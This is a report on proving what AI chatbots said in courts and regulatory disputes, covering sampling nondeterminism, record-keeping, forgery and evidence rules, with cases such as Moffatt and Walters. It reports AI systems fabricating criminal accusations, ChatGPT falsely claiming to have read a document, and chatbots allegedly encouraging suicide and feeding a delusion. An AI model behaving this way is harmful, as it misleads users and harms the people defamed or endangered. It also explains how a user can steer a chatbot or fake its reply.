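# Proving What a Chatbot Said: AI Model Outputs as Evidence in Courts and Regulatory Disputes

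## Why a chatbot's words are hard to prove, and what the law of evidence asks

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes how it should continue, one word or word fragment at a time. The text a user sends is the prompt, the text or image that comes back is the output, and a single output within a conversation is a reply. Replies now regularly appear as evidence. Customers have sued over wrong advice, individuals over false statements about themselves, publishers over copied text, and families over conversations that preceded a death. Prosecutors and regulators also collect such conversations. In all these disputes, someone has to show a court or an agency what a model produced, and the other side may deny it.

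A disputed letter or email usually has a fixed text to look for, often with copies held by both sender and recipient. A chatbot's reply is harder to establish because the same prompt can produce different words a minute later, the maker can change the product without notice, and hidden instructions shape what appears on the screen. Asking the chatbot again therefore proves much less about what it originally said than one might expect.

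### From prompt to screen

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot how long she has to return a pair of headphones. The shop's policy is 30 days, but she later produces a screenshot in which the chatbot's reply is 60 days.

The model received much more than her question. The shop's software put a system prompt before it, a set of instructions that the operator writes and users usually never see. The software may also have added stored memory, notes that the product keeps from earlier conversations. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), a paper about claims that models have made scientific discoveries, points out that many models carry summaries from one chat to the next, so the transcript of a single chat may not be enough to explain a result. By the time the customer asks again the next day, the shop may have edited the system prompt, and the memory may contain notes from her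 first conversation.

Many chatbots also search the web or a company's own files and add what they find to the model's input. These sources can change between two tries, and the search can return different results even when they don't. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, rebuilt a widely used search index from identical data and got different results on 3 of 33 queries.

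The assembled text then goes to a model version, which is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces. A product name can cover many versions over time. Proving which version was running does not prove how it behaved that day, because the software around the weights can also affect its behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company keeps the weights constant for each model ID but can change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and these updates occasionally change the model's behaviour slightly. Sometimes the change in behaviour is large. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's serving software that went unnoticed for weeks and blocked the most likely words, so that English prompts could produce Thai or Chinese characters.

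The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a procedure called sampling picks one at random according to those probabilities. This repeats until the reply is complete. An output filter may then block or replace some of the text, and the app formats the result for display.

Even the displayed conversation can change. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, a proposal for tamper-evident chat records, observe that users can regenerate replies, edit old prompts, delete messages and branch into alternative conversations, so it is unclear which history is the "true" one. The conversation in the customer's account may no longer match what she saw, even if nobody has forged anything.

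### Temperature, seeds and rounding

Say the reply so far reads "You can return them within", and the model gives three candidates for the next word the scores 2, 1 and 0. A setting called temperature, written T, governs how the scores become probabilities. The computer divides each score by T, raises the number e to the result, and scales the three values so that they add up to one:

p(word) = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all candidates

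| Next word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| 14 | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 60 | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

Raising the temperature gives lower-scoring words a better chance of being chosen. At temperature zero, the software takes the word with the highest score.

To pick a word at T = 1, the computer can draw a number between 0 and 1. A draw below 0.665 gives "30", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "14", and anything higher gives "60". A seed is a number that makes these draws repeatable. If the seed leads to a draw of 0.95, the customer reads "60", and the same seed with the same probabilities will give "60" again. At T = 0.5, the same draw gives "14". Karvonen and colleagues explain that most current serving software instead adds seeded noise to the scores and picks the word with the highest total, which gives the same odds.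 A real reply involves hundreds of these picks, and each chosen word feeds into the next computation, so one early difference can change the rest of the text.

Rerunning a prompt with the same settings and seed is an imperfect test of a disputed reply, because the output can still vary. When OpenAI introduced a seed for developers, it promised only a "best effort". OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) shows five requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars, all with seed 123 and temperature zero. They returned four different texts. All five replies carried the same system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI attached so that developers could notice changes in its servers. Microsoft also warns customers that replies can vary even when both seed and fingerprint match.

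Some newer models do not offer the controls. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documentation, the system ignores any custom temperature. Suzuki tested fourteen commercial deployments in October 2026. Eight rejected a temperature of zero, and four, all Google's, accepted the value but ignored it. If a court orders an expert to "run it again at temperature zero," the product may not be able to do so.

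Even where temperature zero works, replies can still differ because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a two-line example. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it returns 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it subtracts the large number from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

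Thinking Machines attributes the change in order from one request to the next to server load. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums. A customer's scores therefore depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that the many cores inside a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines considers this mostly wrong, since the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same bits when repeated a thousand times. The small changes in scores usually don't affect the words, but they can swap two candidates that are almost tied. Software exists that removes the effect, but a customer cannot assume that a commercial provider runs it. Twelve of Suzuki's fourteen deployments changed at least one verdict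 when they received the same request again.

### What a complete record of one reply would contain

If nobody can count on recreating a reply, the evidence has to come from what somebody stored at the time. A full record of the customer's exchange would contain:

- the prompt and the whole conversation around it, including edits, regenerated replies and deletions;
- the system prompt, the stored memory and the retrieved pages, as they stood at that moment;
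- the model version, and the route to it, since the same version can behave differently through its maker's own service and through a cloud reseller;
- the temperature, the other sampling settings and the seed;
- the numerical precision, the serving software with its settings, and the type of processor;
- the raw output, whatever a filter did to it, and the text as displayed;
- the time, the account, and hashes of the texts (a hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes).

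Some disputes need only part of this. The conversation, the displayed text and the time would be enough to show that "60" appeared on the customer's screen. The entries on precision and processors matter mainly to an expert who wants to run the model again.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that keeps a record of roughly this kind. For each run it stores the model, temperature and seed, and for each call to the model it logs the time and the hashes of the prompt and response. The tool cannot guarantee identical output, so its documentation bases the claim of reproducibility on the logged hashes. By default it stores only the hashes, to protect privacy. This is a drawback in a lawsuit, because a hash can confirm a text that somebody still has but cannot be used to recover a lost one.

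The larger difficulty is that no single party holds the whole record. The customer has what appeared on her screen. The shop has the system prompt and the documents it gave the model. The model's provider has the version, the settings and perhaps a log of the conversation and its technical details. Xing and colleagues call this an evidentiary asymmetry, since providers alone control how they store and present the history. Models that people run on their own computers are an exception. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) shows that an examiner with the machine can find model manifests, file metadata and saved settings, and use them to explain how a text was generated.

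### Three things a party may want to prove

The customer who wants the shop to honour 60 days has to prove that the chatbot showed her a particular text at a particular time. She does not need to prove that the text was true or that the chatbot made the mistake more than once.

A consumer agency that accuses the shop of misleading the public wants to show how often the chatbot gives wrong information. It might claim that the chatbot overstates the return period in about one conversation in eleven. One screenshot cannot establish that rate. The agency has to ask the chatbot the question many times, or take a fair sample of real conversations, and report the prompts, version, settings and dates, because the figure holds only under those conditions. The rate makes an individual customer's story plausible but doesn't show that it happened.

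Reliability requires separate proof. If the customer photographs her broken headphones, asks the chatbot what went wrong, and offers its reply, "a manufacturing defect", as proof of the defect, the court has to decide whether the reply can be trusted as true. A flawless log does not help with that, and neither does getting the same reply repeatedly. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a study of language models in policing, warns that reliability is not simply repeatability. A chatbot that blames the manufacturer every time may be wrong every time. Suzuki, who built a system that returned identical output on every rerun with its configuration held fixed, concedes the same point about that system.

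These aims are easy to mix up, and much of the confusion in the case law seems to come from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Forged, steered and selected outputs

A forged output is text the model never produced. For example, if a chatbot replies "30 days", a customer can use her browser's developer tools to change the 30 to 60, then take a screenshot. The screenshot is unedited, but the page it shows was altered. Xing and colleagues add that people can silently edit exported text, and that a shared link often leads to a server copy that can change later. The best evidence against forgery is a record held by someone else, such as the provider's log.

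When a user steers a chatbot toward an answer, the resulting text is still genuine. The customer might first type "For this game, answer every question about returns with 60 days", then ask her question and crop the screenshot to show only the last exchange. The log will confirm that the model returned those words. Finding out how she got them requires the earlier conversation, along with any stored memory and custom settings.

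A customer can get the reply she wants without a trick prompt by repeating a question and selecting from the answers. With the probabilities in the table at T = 1, each fresh attempt has a 9% chance of producing "60". If she asks twenty times, she has an 85% chance of seeing it at least once, and she can present that one reply without mentioning the other nineteen. A log of that one conversation would show nothing suspicious, so the opponent has to find the discarded attempts, possibly across several accounts. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* notes that scientific claims about models have the same problem, because researchers seldom report failed attempts.

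The shop can also be selective. Its lawyers might ask the chatbot the question twenty times, never see "60", and argue that the screenshot must be fake. If the chatbot replies "60" 9% of the time, there is still about a 15% chance that it won't appear in twenty tries. If the rate is 1%, the chance is about 82%. Failure to reproduce a rare reply is weak evidence that it never occurred, and weaker still if the shop has since changed the system prompt.

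### What US courts require

In a US federal court, the customer first has to authenticate her screenshot by showing that it is what she says it is. Rule 901(a) of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is. *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, a guide by a federal judge, a law professor and a trial lawyer (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017), describes this as a mild standard, no stricter for digital items than for paper. The customer meets it if a reasonable juror could find the screenshot more likely than not to be genuine.

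They work through an invented case in which an employee offers a damning email from her supervisor. If the supervisor's lawyer argues only that anyone could have used the computer and that emails are easy to fake, the judge should admit the email, because no digital evidence would ever be admitted if the mere possibility of hacking were enough to exclude it. If the supervisor instead brings witnesses who place him in a meeting at the time, there is a real dispute of fact, so the judge admits the email conditionally and the jury decides who wrote it. The headphones case would presumably go the same way. The jury could consider the argument that screenshots are easy to fake, but that argument alone would not keep the screenshot out. If a server log showed "30", the jury would decide which record to believe.

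Two of the examples in Rule 901(b) fit a chatbot's reply. Under 901(b)(1), a witness with knowledge can testify that the item is what it is claimed to be, so the customer can swear that the screenshot shows what she saw. Rule 901(b)(9) covers evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Witness testimony is the simpler and more common route. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examined nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed 901(b)(9). Thirteen also mentioned a witness with knowledge, and the party offering the evidence had relied on 901(b)(9) itself in only two.

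For a chatbot, the phrase "accurate result" could mean either that the log faithfully records what the model returned or that the reply is true. Only the first should matter to someone proving what a single reply said. Courts have confused the two before, for instance by asking for proof that Google Earth is reliable to authenticate a screenshot of it, and one scholar has called for the rule's repeal because of such mistakes.

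A written certification can replace a live witness. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify a record that an electronic system generated, and Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives website contents and a security system's entry records as examples under 902(13), and a copy of a phone or hard drive as an example under 902(14). An employee of the provider could therefore certify the chatbot's log under 902(13), and an examiner could certify a copy of the customer's phone under 902(14), typically by comparing hashes. Matching hashes prove only that the copy matches the phone, so they would not reveal whether the customer had doctored the screenshot before the phone was copied. Under either rule, the party offering the evidence must give the opponent written notice and a chance to inspect the material.

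A separate rule excludes hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. Machine output usually falls outside this rule, because Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it. An essay from Pace University notes that courts do not treat breathalyser readings and GPS data as hearsay, but argues that chatbots fit this comparison less well because their output sounds like testimony and was shaped by human-made training data. The customer who wants to prove a single reply does not need to settle this debate, since she is not offering "60 days" as the truth about the shop's policy. The user's own prompts are a person's words, but Rule 801(d)(2) takes them out of the hearsay definition when the other side offers them against the user.

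None of this tests whether a reply is reliable. If an expert presents the model's conclusion, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the conclusion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and sound methods. A proposed Rule 707 would extend that test to AI output offered without an expert.

### Admissibility and weight

If evidence is admissible, the jury, or the judge in a trial without one, may consider it, but they still decide its weight, meaning how much it counts. Because the threshold for authenticity is low, most arguments about forged, steered and selected replies concern weight, and they depend on what the opponent can find out. A cropped screenshot may be believed if a witness who sounds truthful supports it and the provider has deleted the log.

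The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) notes that a party can cross-examine a human expert but not a machine, so the weight of machine evidence may be harder to challenge once a court has admitted it. The committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules, has also prepared a rule on deepfakes but has not approved it. According to its May 2026 agenda book, the opponent would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the item is a deepfake. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The rule would make it harder to get forgeries admitted, but it would do little about steering or selection, where the text is real.

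Civil-law countries mostly do not use this two-stage scheme. In Germany, section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets the judge decide whether a factual claim is true, by free conviction and on the whole content of the proceedings, and requires the judgment to give reasons. The judge can consider a screenshot, a log or a set of test prompts, and may believe one and discount another. The opponent's response also matters a great deal, because under section 138 a German civil court generally treats a fact as admitted if the other side does not dispute it. If a shop never contests a customer's screenshot, the customer may not have to prove it.

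## A reply saved by the user: Moffatt v. Air Canada, Walters v. OpenAI and forensic standards

A nearly uncontested screenshot decided a well-known Canadian case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the refund, but the airline's staff said it did not allow applications after travel. The dispute, over $880, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

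### Why a screenshot was enough for Moffatt

Moffatt's evidence of the reply was a screenshot showing the 90-day offer and the words "bereavement fares" as a link to another page on the airline's site. The policy on that page ruled out refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) accepted that Moffatt had relied on the reply and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. The decision mentions no server log, page source or expert.

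Air Canada had already conceded what the chatbot said, which is what a log would have proved. In February 2023 Moffatt emailed the screenshot to the airline. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. After that email, Air Canada could hardly call the screenshot a forgery, and it did not do so. It argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. It did not dispute the text of the reply in either argument. The airline also denied "each and every" allegation in a standard form, but offered no evidence for the denial.

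The tribunal's procedure also helped Moffatt. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would not admit, and it decided the case on paper, so nobody cross-examined Moffatt about the screenshot. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the decision does not establish whether the chatbot used a language model.

Rivers did draw an adverse inference against the airline about the price of a bereavement fare, assuming that it had held back evidence because the evidence would not have helped it. The same reasoning might one day count against an operator that fails to produce its chat logs, but Rivers did not decide that. *Moffatt* is much more useful as authority on who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes than on how to prove them.

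### Walters v. OpenAI: one accusation and the session around it

Mark Walters lost his case even though he had a far better record of the disputed reply than Moffatt did. Walters, a US radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Taken alone, the output is very damaging because it names Walters, calls him the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, and describes a lawsuit against him that never existed.

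OpenAI gave the court row-by-row logs of the journalist Frederick Riehl's sessions, his account records and his screenshots. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which is one party's version, on 3 May 2023 Riehl pasted sections of a real complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. The foundation had just filed that complaint against Washington State's attorney general.

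He then opened a new conversation and pasted only the web address of the complaint. One second later ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. Riehl sent the address again with no other text. This time the reply contained an apology, a claim to have reviewed the document, and a summary about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. He sent the address a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read it. ChatGPT answered yes, and its new summary named Walters.

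When Riehl later asked for news reports about the case, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge stopped in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. He also complained that its output had nothing to do with the document, and ChatGPT answered that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

Throughout the session, a line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". OpenAI proved this with Riehl's own screenshots. A log of prompts and replies can easily omit such a warning because it is displayed outside the conversation, so even a provider with a complete log may need the user's screenshot to show that the warning appeared.

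In May 2025 Judge Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output for "actual facts", given the warnings and the knowledge cutoff. Riehl had established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was untrue. According to the ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert testified that the output itself contained warnings, contradictions and "other red flags". Tedone's *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (2026) lists two further grounds for the ruling, each sufficient alone: Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part, and he had no recoverable damages.

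Walters (2025) read the same session differently in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. He argued that ChatGPT had described another case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, and supplied the full text of an invented complaint, rather than garbling the real one. Some evidence supported this. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Riehl testified to suspecting, at one point, that ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit in files that were not public. Walters also used the warnings against OpenAI, arguing that a company that keeps telling users its product makes things up must know it is spreading falsehoods. The judge was not persuaded. The log could show only the words and their order, and the evidence of what Riehl believed came from his deposition.

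The next day Riehl and Walters each tried to reproduce the reply by entering Riehl's prompts again, word for word, but neither got the accusation. OpenAI used this to present the error as a "momentary misstep". It did not suggest that the accusation had never appeared, since its own log contained it. Without the log, a defendant could have offered the same failed replay as evidence that Riehl's screenshots were fake. That would have been a poor argument, because two fresh attempts can easily miss an occasional reply. Retyping the prompts also doesn't recreate the conversation, because once one reply differs, the model receives the remaining prompts in a different context.

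### Later suits: steering, dates and repeated searches

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the argument is about whether the models were steered into producing false statements. Robby Starbuck, a US conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 outputs that he dated between 14 August and 17 October of that year. Many were accusations that he had committed sexual assault or other crimes. Dataconomy reports that Google, in its court filing, blames "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and objects that Starbuck does not give his exact prompts. A summary by the news aggregator Particle News, *Robby Starbuck sues Google alleging AI defamed him with fabricated crimes*, adds that Google could not replicate many of the prompts in its consumer products. Google also pointed out that Gemma, one of the models involved, is an open model distinct from its Gemini app. If an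 output came from a copy of an open model on a user's own computer, Google would normally have no log of it, and the user could have chosen the system prompt and settings.

In July, the Delaware judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). At this stage she had to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in his favour, so she would not infer that he had used manipulative prompts. She also declined to rely on Google's disclaimers, because the record did not show which users had seen which wording. *Walters* did not help Google, since the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. The ruling leaves Starbuck's prompts and settings to be examined in discovery.

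The complaint also puts the number of people who received false statements about Starbuck at 2,843,917. That figure came from Google's AI, as did an alleged admission that Google had engineered a bias against him. A perfect recording of these replies would prove only that the model returned them. Starbuck needs proof that they are reliable to use them as a count of readers or as evidence of Google's intentions. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that, by his own account, routinely makes false statements about him. Adams held that it was at least possible that the model tracked its users and reported the number correctly, and left the matter for later. The figure seems unlikely to survive discovery unless Google's records support it.

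Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, recorded the answers it complained about more carefully. Its complaint, served with Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), concerns AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places with its search results. The summaries said that the state's attorney general had sued the company, which was false. For most of the answers, the complaint gives the text, the full search address and a copy as an exhibit. The copy is essential because the address contains the query and some browser details but not the answer, and opening it runs a new search. The central accusation recurred across queries, but the details varied, with one answer dating the supposed lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024.

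Wolf River also has evidence from people it did not control. In March 2025 a worried customer sent one of its sales representatives a screenshot of an answer. Google would find it harder to argue that Wolf River had steered that output. Wolf River also captured the disclaimer, which readers could see only after clicking "Show more". After *Walters*, the position of a warning may matter as much as its wording. No court has yet ruled on these points in the case. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports the latest known ruling, in which a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state court in January because Google had asked too late to move it.

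Captures taken at different times can show that an error persists. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, amended his complaint in October 2026. He alleges that in May 2025 and again in June 2026, AI Overviews displayed a false statement that he was serving a life sentence. In September, before the amendment, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed. The allegations remain unproven.

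A Munich court has relied on repeated searches. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, companies accused of fraud in an AI Overview got a similarly structured answer from a second search on 26 January 2026. A third search on 10 February, after they sent Google a formal warning, returned an answer "similar in substance". Similarity in substance is a more sensible test than word-for-word repetition, at least for someone who wants Google to stop making an accusation. Connor reports for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI output blindly. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final.

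### How to fake a reply

Forgery was not the main dispute in any of these cases, but a user can change a reply in less than a minute with the browser's developer tools. The user right-clicks on the reply, chooses "Inspect" and retypes the text in the panel that opens. The genuine web address and padlock icon remain because they relate to the connection to the site, not to later edits to the page. An examiner who checks a screenshot of the edited page for mismatched compression or blurred edges will find neither.

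Reloading the page normally fetches the stored conversation again and removes the edit. A browser extension can defeat this check by making the same substitution every time the page loads, even when someone films the reload. Other records are no harder to fake. A web page saved to disk is a text file that anyone can edit, and a user can create a picture of a chat that never took place with an image editor. The date on a file comes from the computer's clock, which the user can set.

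### What forensic standards require

Examiners have guidance on how to collect digital evidence, which is easy to alter. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers how to identify, collect, acquire and preserve it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a guide to forensic techniques, and the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic practitioners, publishes best practices. The Berkeley Protocol, from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, is for investigators who collect online material about human rights violations and other serious crimes.

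Identification means working out which items may hold evidence and which of them will disappear first. This step applies easily to a chatbot, where the evidence may be on the user's device, in the account, in the operator's system or in the provider's log. The most fragile item is often a chat window that loses its contents when the user closes it.

Forensic standards for capturing evidence are harder to apply to chatbots. An examiner with a seized hard drive connects it through a device that prevents changes to it, then copies every bit. A chatbot user cannot copy the provider's servers that way. The Berkeley Protocol is a better model because it covers web pages that the investigator does not control. It calls for the web address, the page's source code, a full-page image with the date and time, embedded files and metadata, details of who collected the material, and a hash.

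Hashing and chain of custody work for a chatbot record as they do for any other file. The chain of custody is a written history of who held the evidence, when, and why they passed it on. But both methods begin when the record is captured, so neither reveals edits made before then.

Repeatability is the difficult requirement. Under ISO/IEC 27037, a process is repeatable if the same method with the same tools under the same conditions gives the same result. It is reproducible if the result also holds with different tools and under different conditions. Two examiners who copy the same undamaged, write-protected drive should get identical hashes. With a chatbot, an examiner can usually reopen a stored conversation and get the same text, as long as the user has not changed it and the provider still keeps it. If the examiner asks the question again, the new reply may agree in substance, but even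 one different letter produces a completely different hash.

The international guideline does not require examiners to be able to repeat an acquisition exactly when the evidence changes or disappears. A running computer's memory, for example, changes while an examiner copies it. In such cases the guideline relies on a sound process and thorough documentation. The same approach should apply to a chatbot's reply, so the guideline does not support an opponent who insists that an expert regenerate the reply before a court may look at the screenshot.

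### Capturing one conversation

Suppose the headphones customer has just read "60 days", and that the shop's chatbot offers share links and account exports, as ChatGPT does. Many shop chatbots offer neither. She was not recording when the reply appeared, so she can only record the stored conversation. She should not type anything more or press "regenerate", because any further activity changes the conversation she is trying to preserve.

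1. She takes a screenshot of the whole window, including the web address and the clock. If the chat disappears, she still has a picture of it. The picture alone rules out very little.

2. She starts a screen recording, reloads the page and scrolls slowly from the first message to the last. She also opens the settings that show custom instructions and stored memory. This rules out a retouched image and a simple edit in the developer tools, and it exposes a trick prompt earlier in the chat. A browser extension that rewrites the page could still fool the viewer.

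3. She saves the page source. Many chat pages load the conversation separately, so the source may not contain the reply at all. She therefore reloads the page with the browser's network log running and saves that too, since it records the data that the server sent. If someone changed the text only on the screen, the network log would still contain "30". The log is an editable file and may include login details, so it needs careful handling.

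4. She creates a share link, and the shop's lawyer opens it on another computer. The page now comes from the chatbot's own site to a browser that the customer has never touched, which rules out tampering on her machine. The lawyer has to check the domain name, since a fake page can look identical. A share link may also leave out context. ChatGPT's links, for example, do not reveal the user's custom instructions. The customer can delete the link later, so the lawyer should save a copy.

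5. She requests an account export. Depending on the service, it may contain message times, the name of the model and any regenerated replies. It can then reveal that she pressed "regenerate" nineteen times before she got "60". It will not reveal attempts in deleted conversations or in a second account, and once the file is on her computer she could edit it.

6. She computes a hash of every file and lists the results in a short document. Anyone who hashes the files again can detect a later change. The export may arrive hours after the rest, in which case it gets its own entry.

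7. She sends the hash of that document to a time-stamping service, which signs it together with the current time. The service never sees the files. Its signature proves that the list existed by then, so she cannot have made the listed files after the shop changed its return policy or after the lawsuit began. They may still be false.

8. She asks someone with no stake in the dispute to repeat the viewing. The witness logs in to her account on the witness's own computer, reads the conversation, takes screenshots and signs a dated note of each step. This rules out an extension on the customer's machine, and it gives the court a second person to question. In France, judicial officers called *commissaires de justice* make formal records of web pages, and they customarily clear the browser's cache and check for a proxy server before they start.

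Even with all eight steps, the customer could have asked the question from several accounts and kept only the best result. The shop's or provider's records are the best way to check that, and cryptographic proof of the web session can make her own copy harder to dispute. Most of this would be excessive for a pair of headphones. A screenshot and a share link are free, and she can email both to the shop the same day. The shop then has to confirm or dispute the reply while it probably still has its own records, and its answer may be an admission like the one Moffatt received.

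## Conversation records in death and criminal cases

A chatbot user who has died can't describe the conversation, so the family has to find a record of it. The company they are suing usually holds the fullest copy. In three US lawsuits, the plaintiffs obtained very different amounts of these records.

### Who held the conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, searched his phone for an explanation, found months of conversations with ChatGPT and printed more than 3,000 pages. In August they sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him act on them. They already had most of the evidence they needed and could quote ChatGPT's replies without a subpoena or OpenAI's help.

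Megan Garcia had a less complete record. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users chat with fictional characters. Garcia quoted many of these conversations when she sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. A year later, she told a US Senate committee that the company was still withholding some of his last messages as trade secrets.

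In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her executor sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusion that she was plotting against him. The estate had only the conversations Soelberg had made public, largely in online videos in which he scrolled through them. These excerpts contain no discussion of killing Adams. As of the latest available information, the executor alleges that OpenAI refused to hand over the rest.

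*Garcia* ended before anyone tested the record at trial. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms.

### Missing context and edited replies

The public argument in *Raine* has been about which parts of the chats were quoted, not whether they were forged. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the family's complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context, so the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In the latest known step in the dispute over the record, OpenAI added in December 2025 that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

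Both sides rely on counts. The Raines allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both numbers could be right. Such counts need the whole chat history and a stated rule for what to include, because a reply that gives a crisis line and then returns to the harmful subject could support either side. A court also can't identify the most damaging reply from a count. PC Gamer reports that Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected that it blamed Adam for breaking the terms of use. He also said the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

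OpenAI also points to messages in which Adam described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he wrote of repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. A log can prove that he typed these statements, but not that they were true. California law lets a defendant in a wrongful-death case offer the dead person's statements despite the hearsay rule, so a jury could consider them.

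Character.AI raised a harder problem because its app let users edit a character's replies. The company said its investigation had found that Setzer himself rewrote some of them to make them sexually explicit. If so, a genuine screenshot could show words under the character's name that the model never produced. The only good evidence either way would be an edit history showing the original reply, the change and the time of each. If anyone had that history, it was the company, which was also the defendant.

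### Chatbot conversations in criminal cases

Prosecutors often want what the user wrote more than what the chatbot answered. Darron Lee, a former professional American football player, is charged with murdering his girlfriend, Gabriella Perpetuo, in Tennessee. At a hearing in March 2026, prosecutors showed messages in which Lee asked ChatGPT what to do about an unresponsive woman and what injuries a fall in the shower would cause. The evidence came from his phone, according to NBC Sports' *Darron Lee used ChatGPT for advice on dealing with "unresponsive" person*.

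The Associated Press reports that the messages contained no admission, and that in one of them Lee called the woman's injuries "self inflicted". The district attorney argued that Lee was asking how to cover up a crime scene. Lee's public defender answered, "Something happened but we don't know what happened."

The times of the messages may matter more than their wording. The exchange began the day before emergency crews found Perpetuo dead, but Lee told officers that he had slept for a long time, found her unresponsive and called for help. The judge found probable cause, and OECD's *NFL Player Indicted for Murder After Consulting ChatGPT* (2026) records the later indictment. There is no reported challenge to the messages' authenticity, and a finding of probable cause would not resolve such a challenge at trial.

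The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht, accused of starting the fire that became the January 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles, shows in more detail how such records are admitted. In *Trial Memorandum*, filed before the first trial, prosecutors Williams, O'Brien and Kim (2026) proposed to authenticate the ChatGPT material through an investigator who knew the case, and argued that Rinderknecht's entries were not hearsay because they were an opposing party's statements. The defence was "not prepared to agree" on either point. The lead agent nevertheless showed the jury the queries in June 2026, so any objection did not exclude them all.

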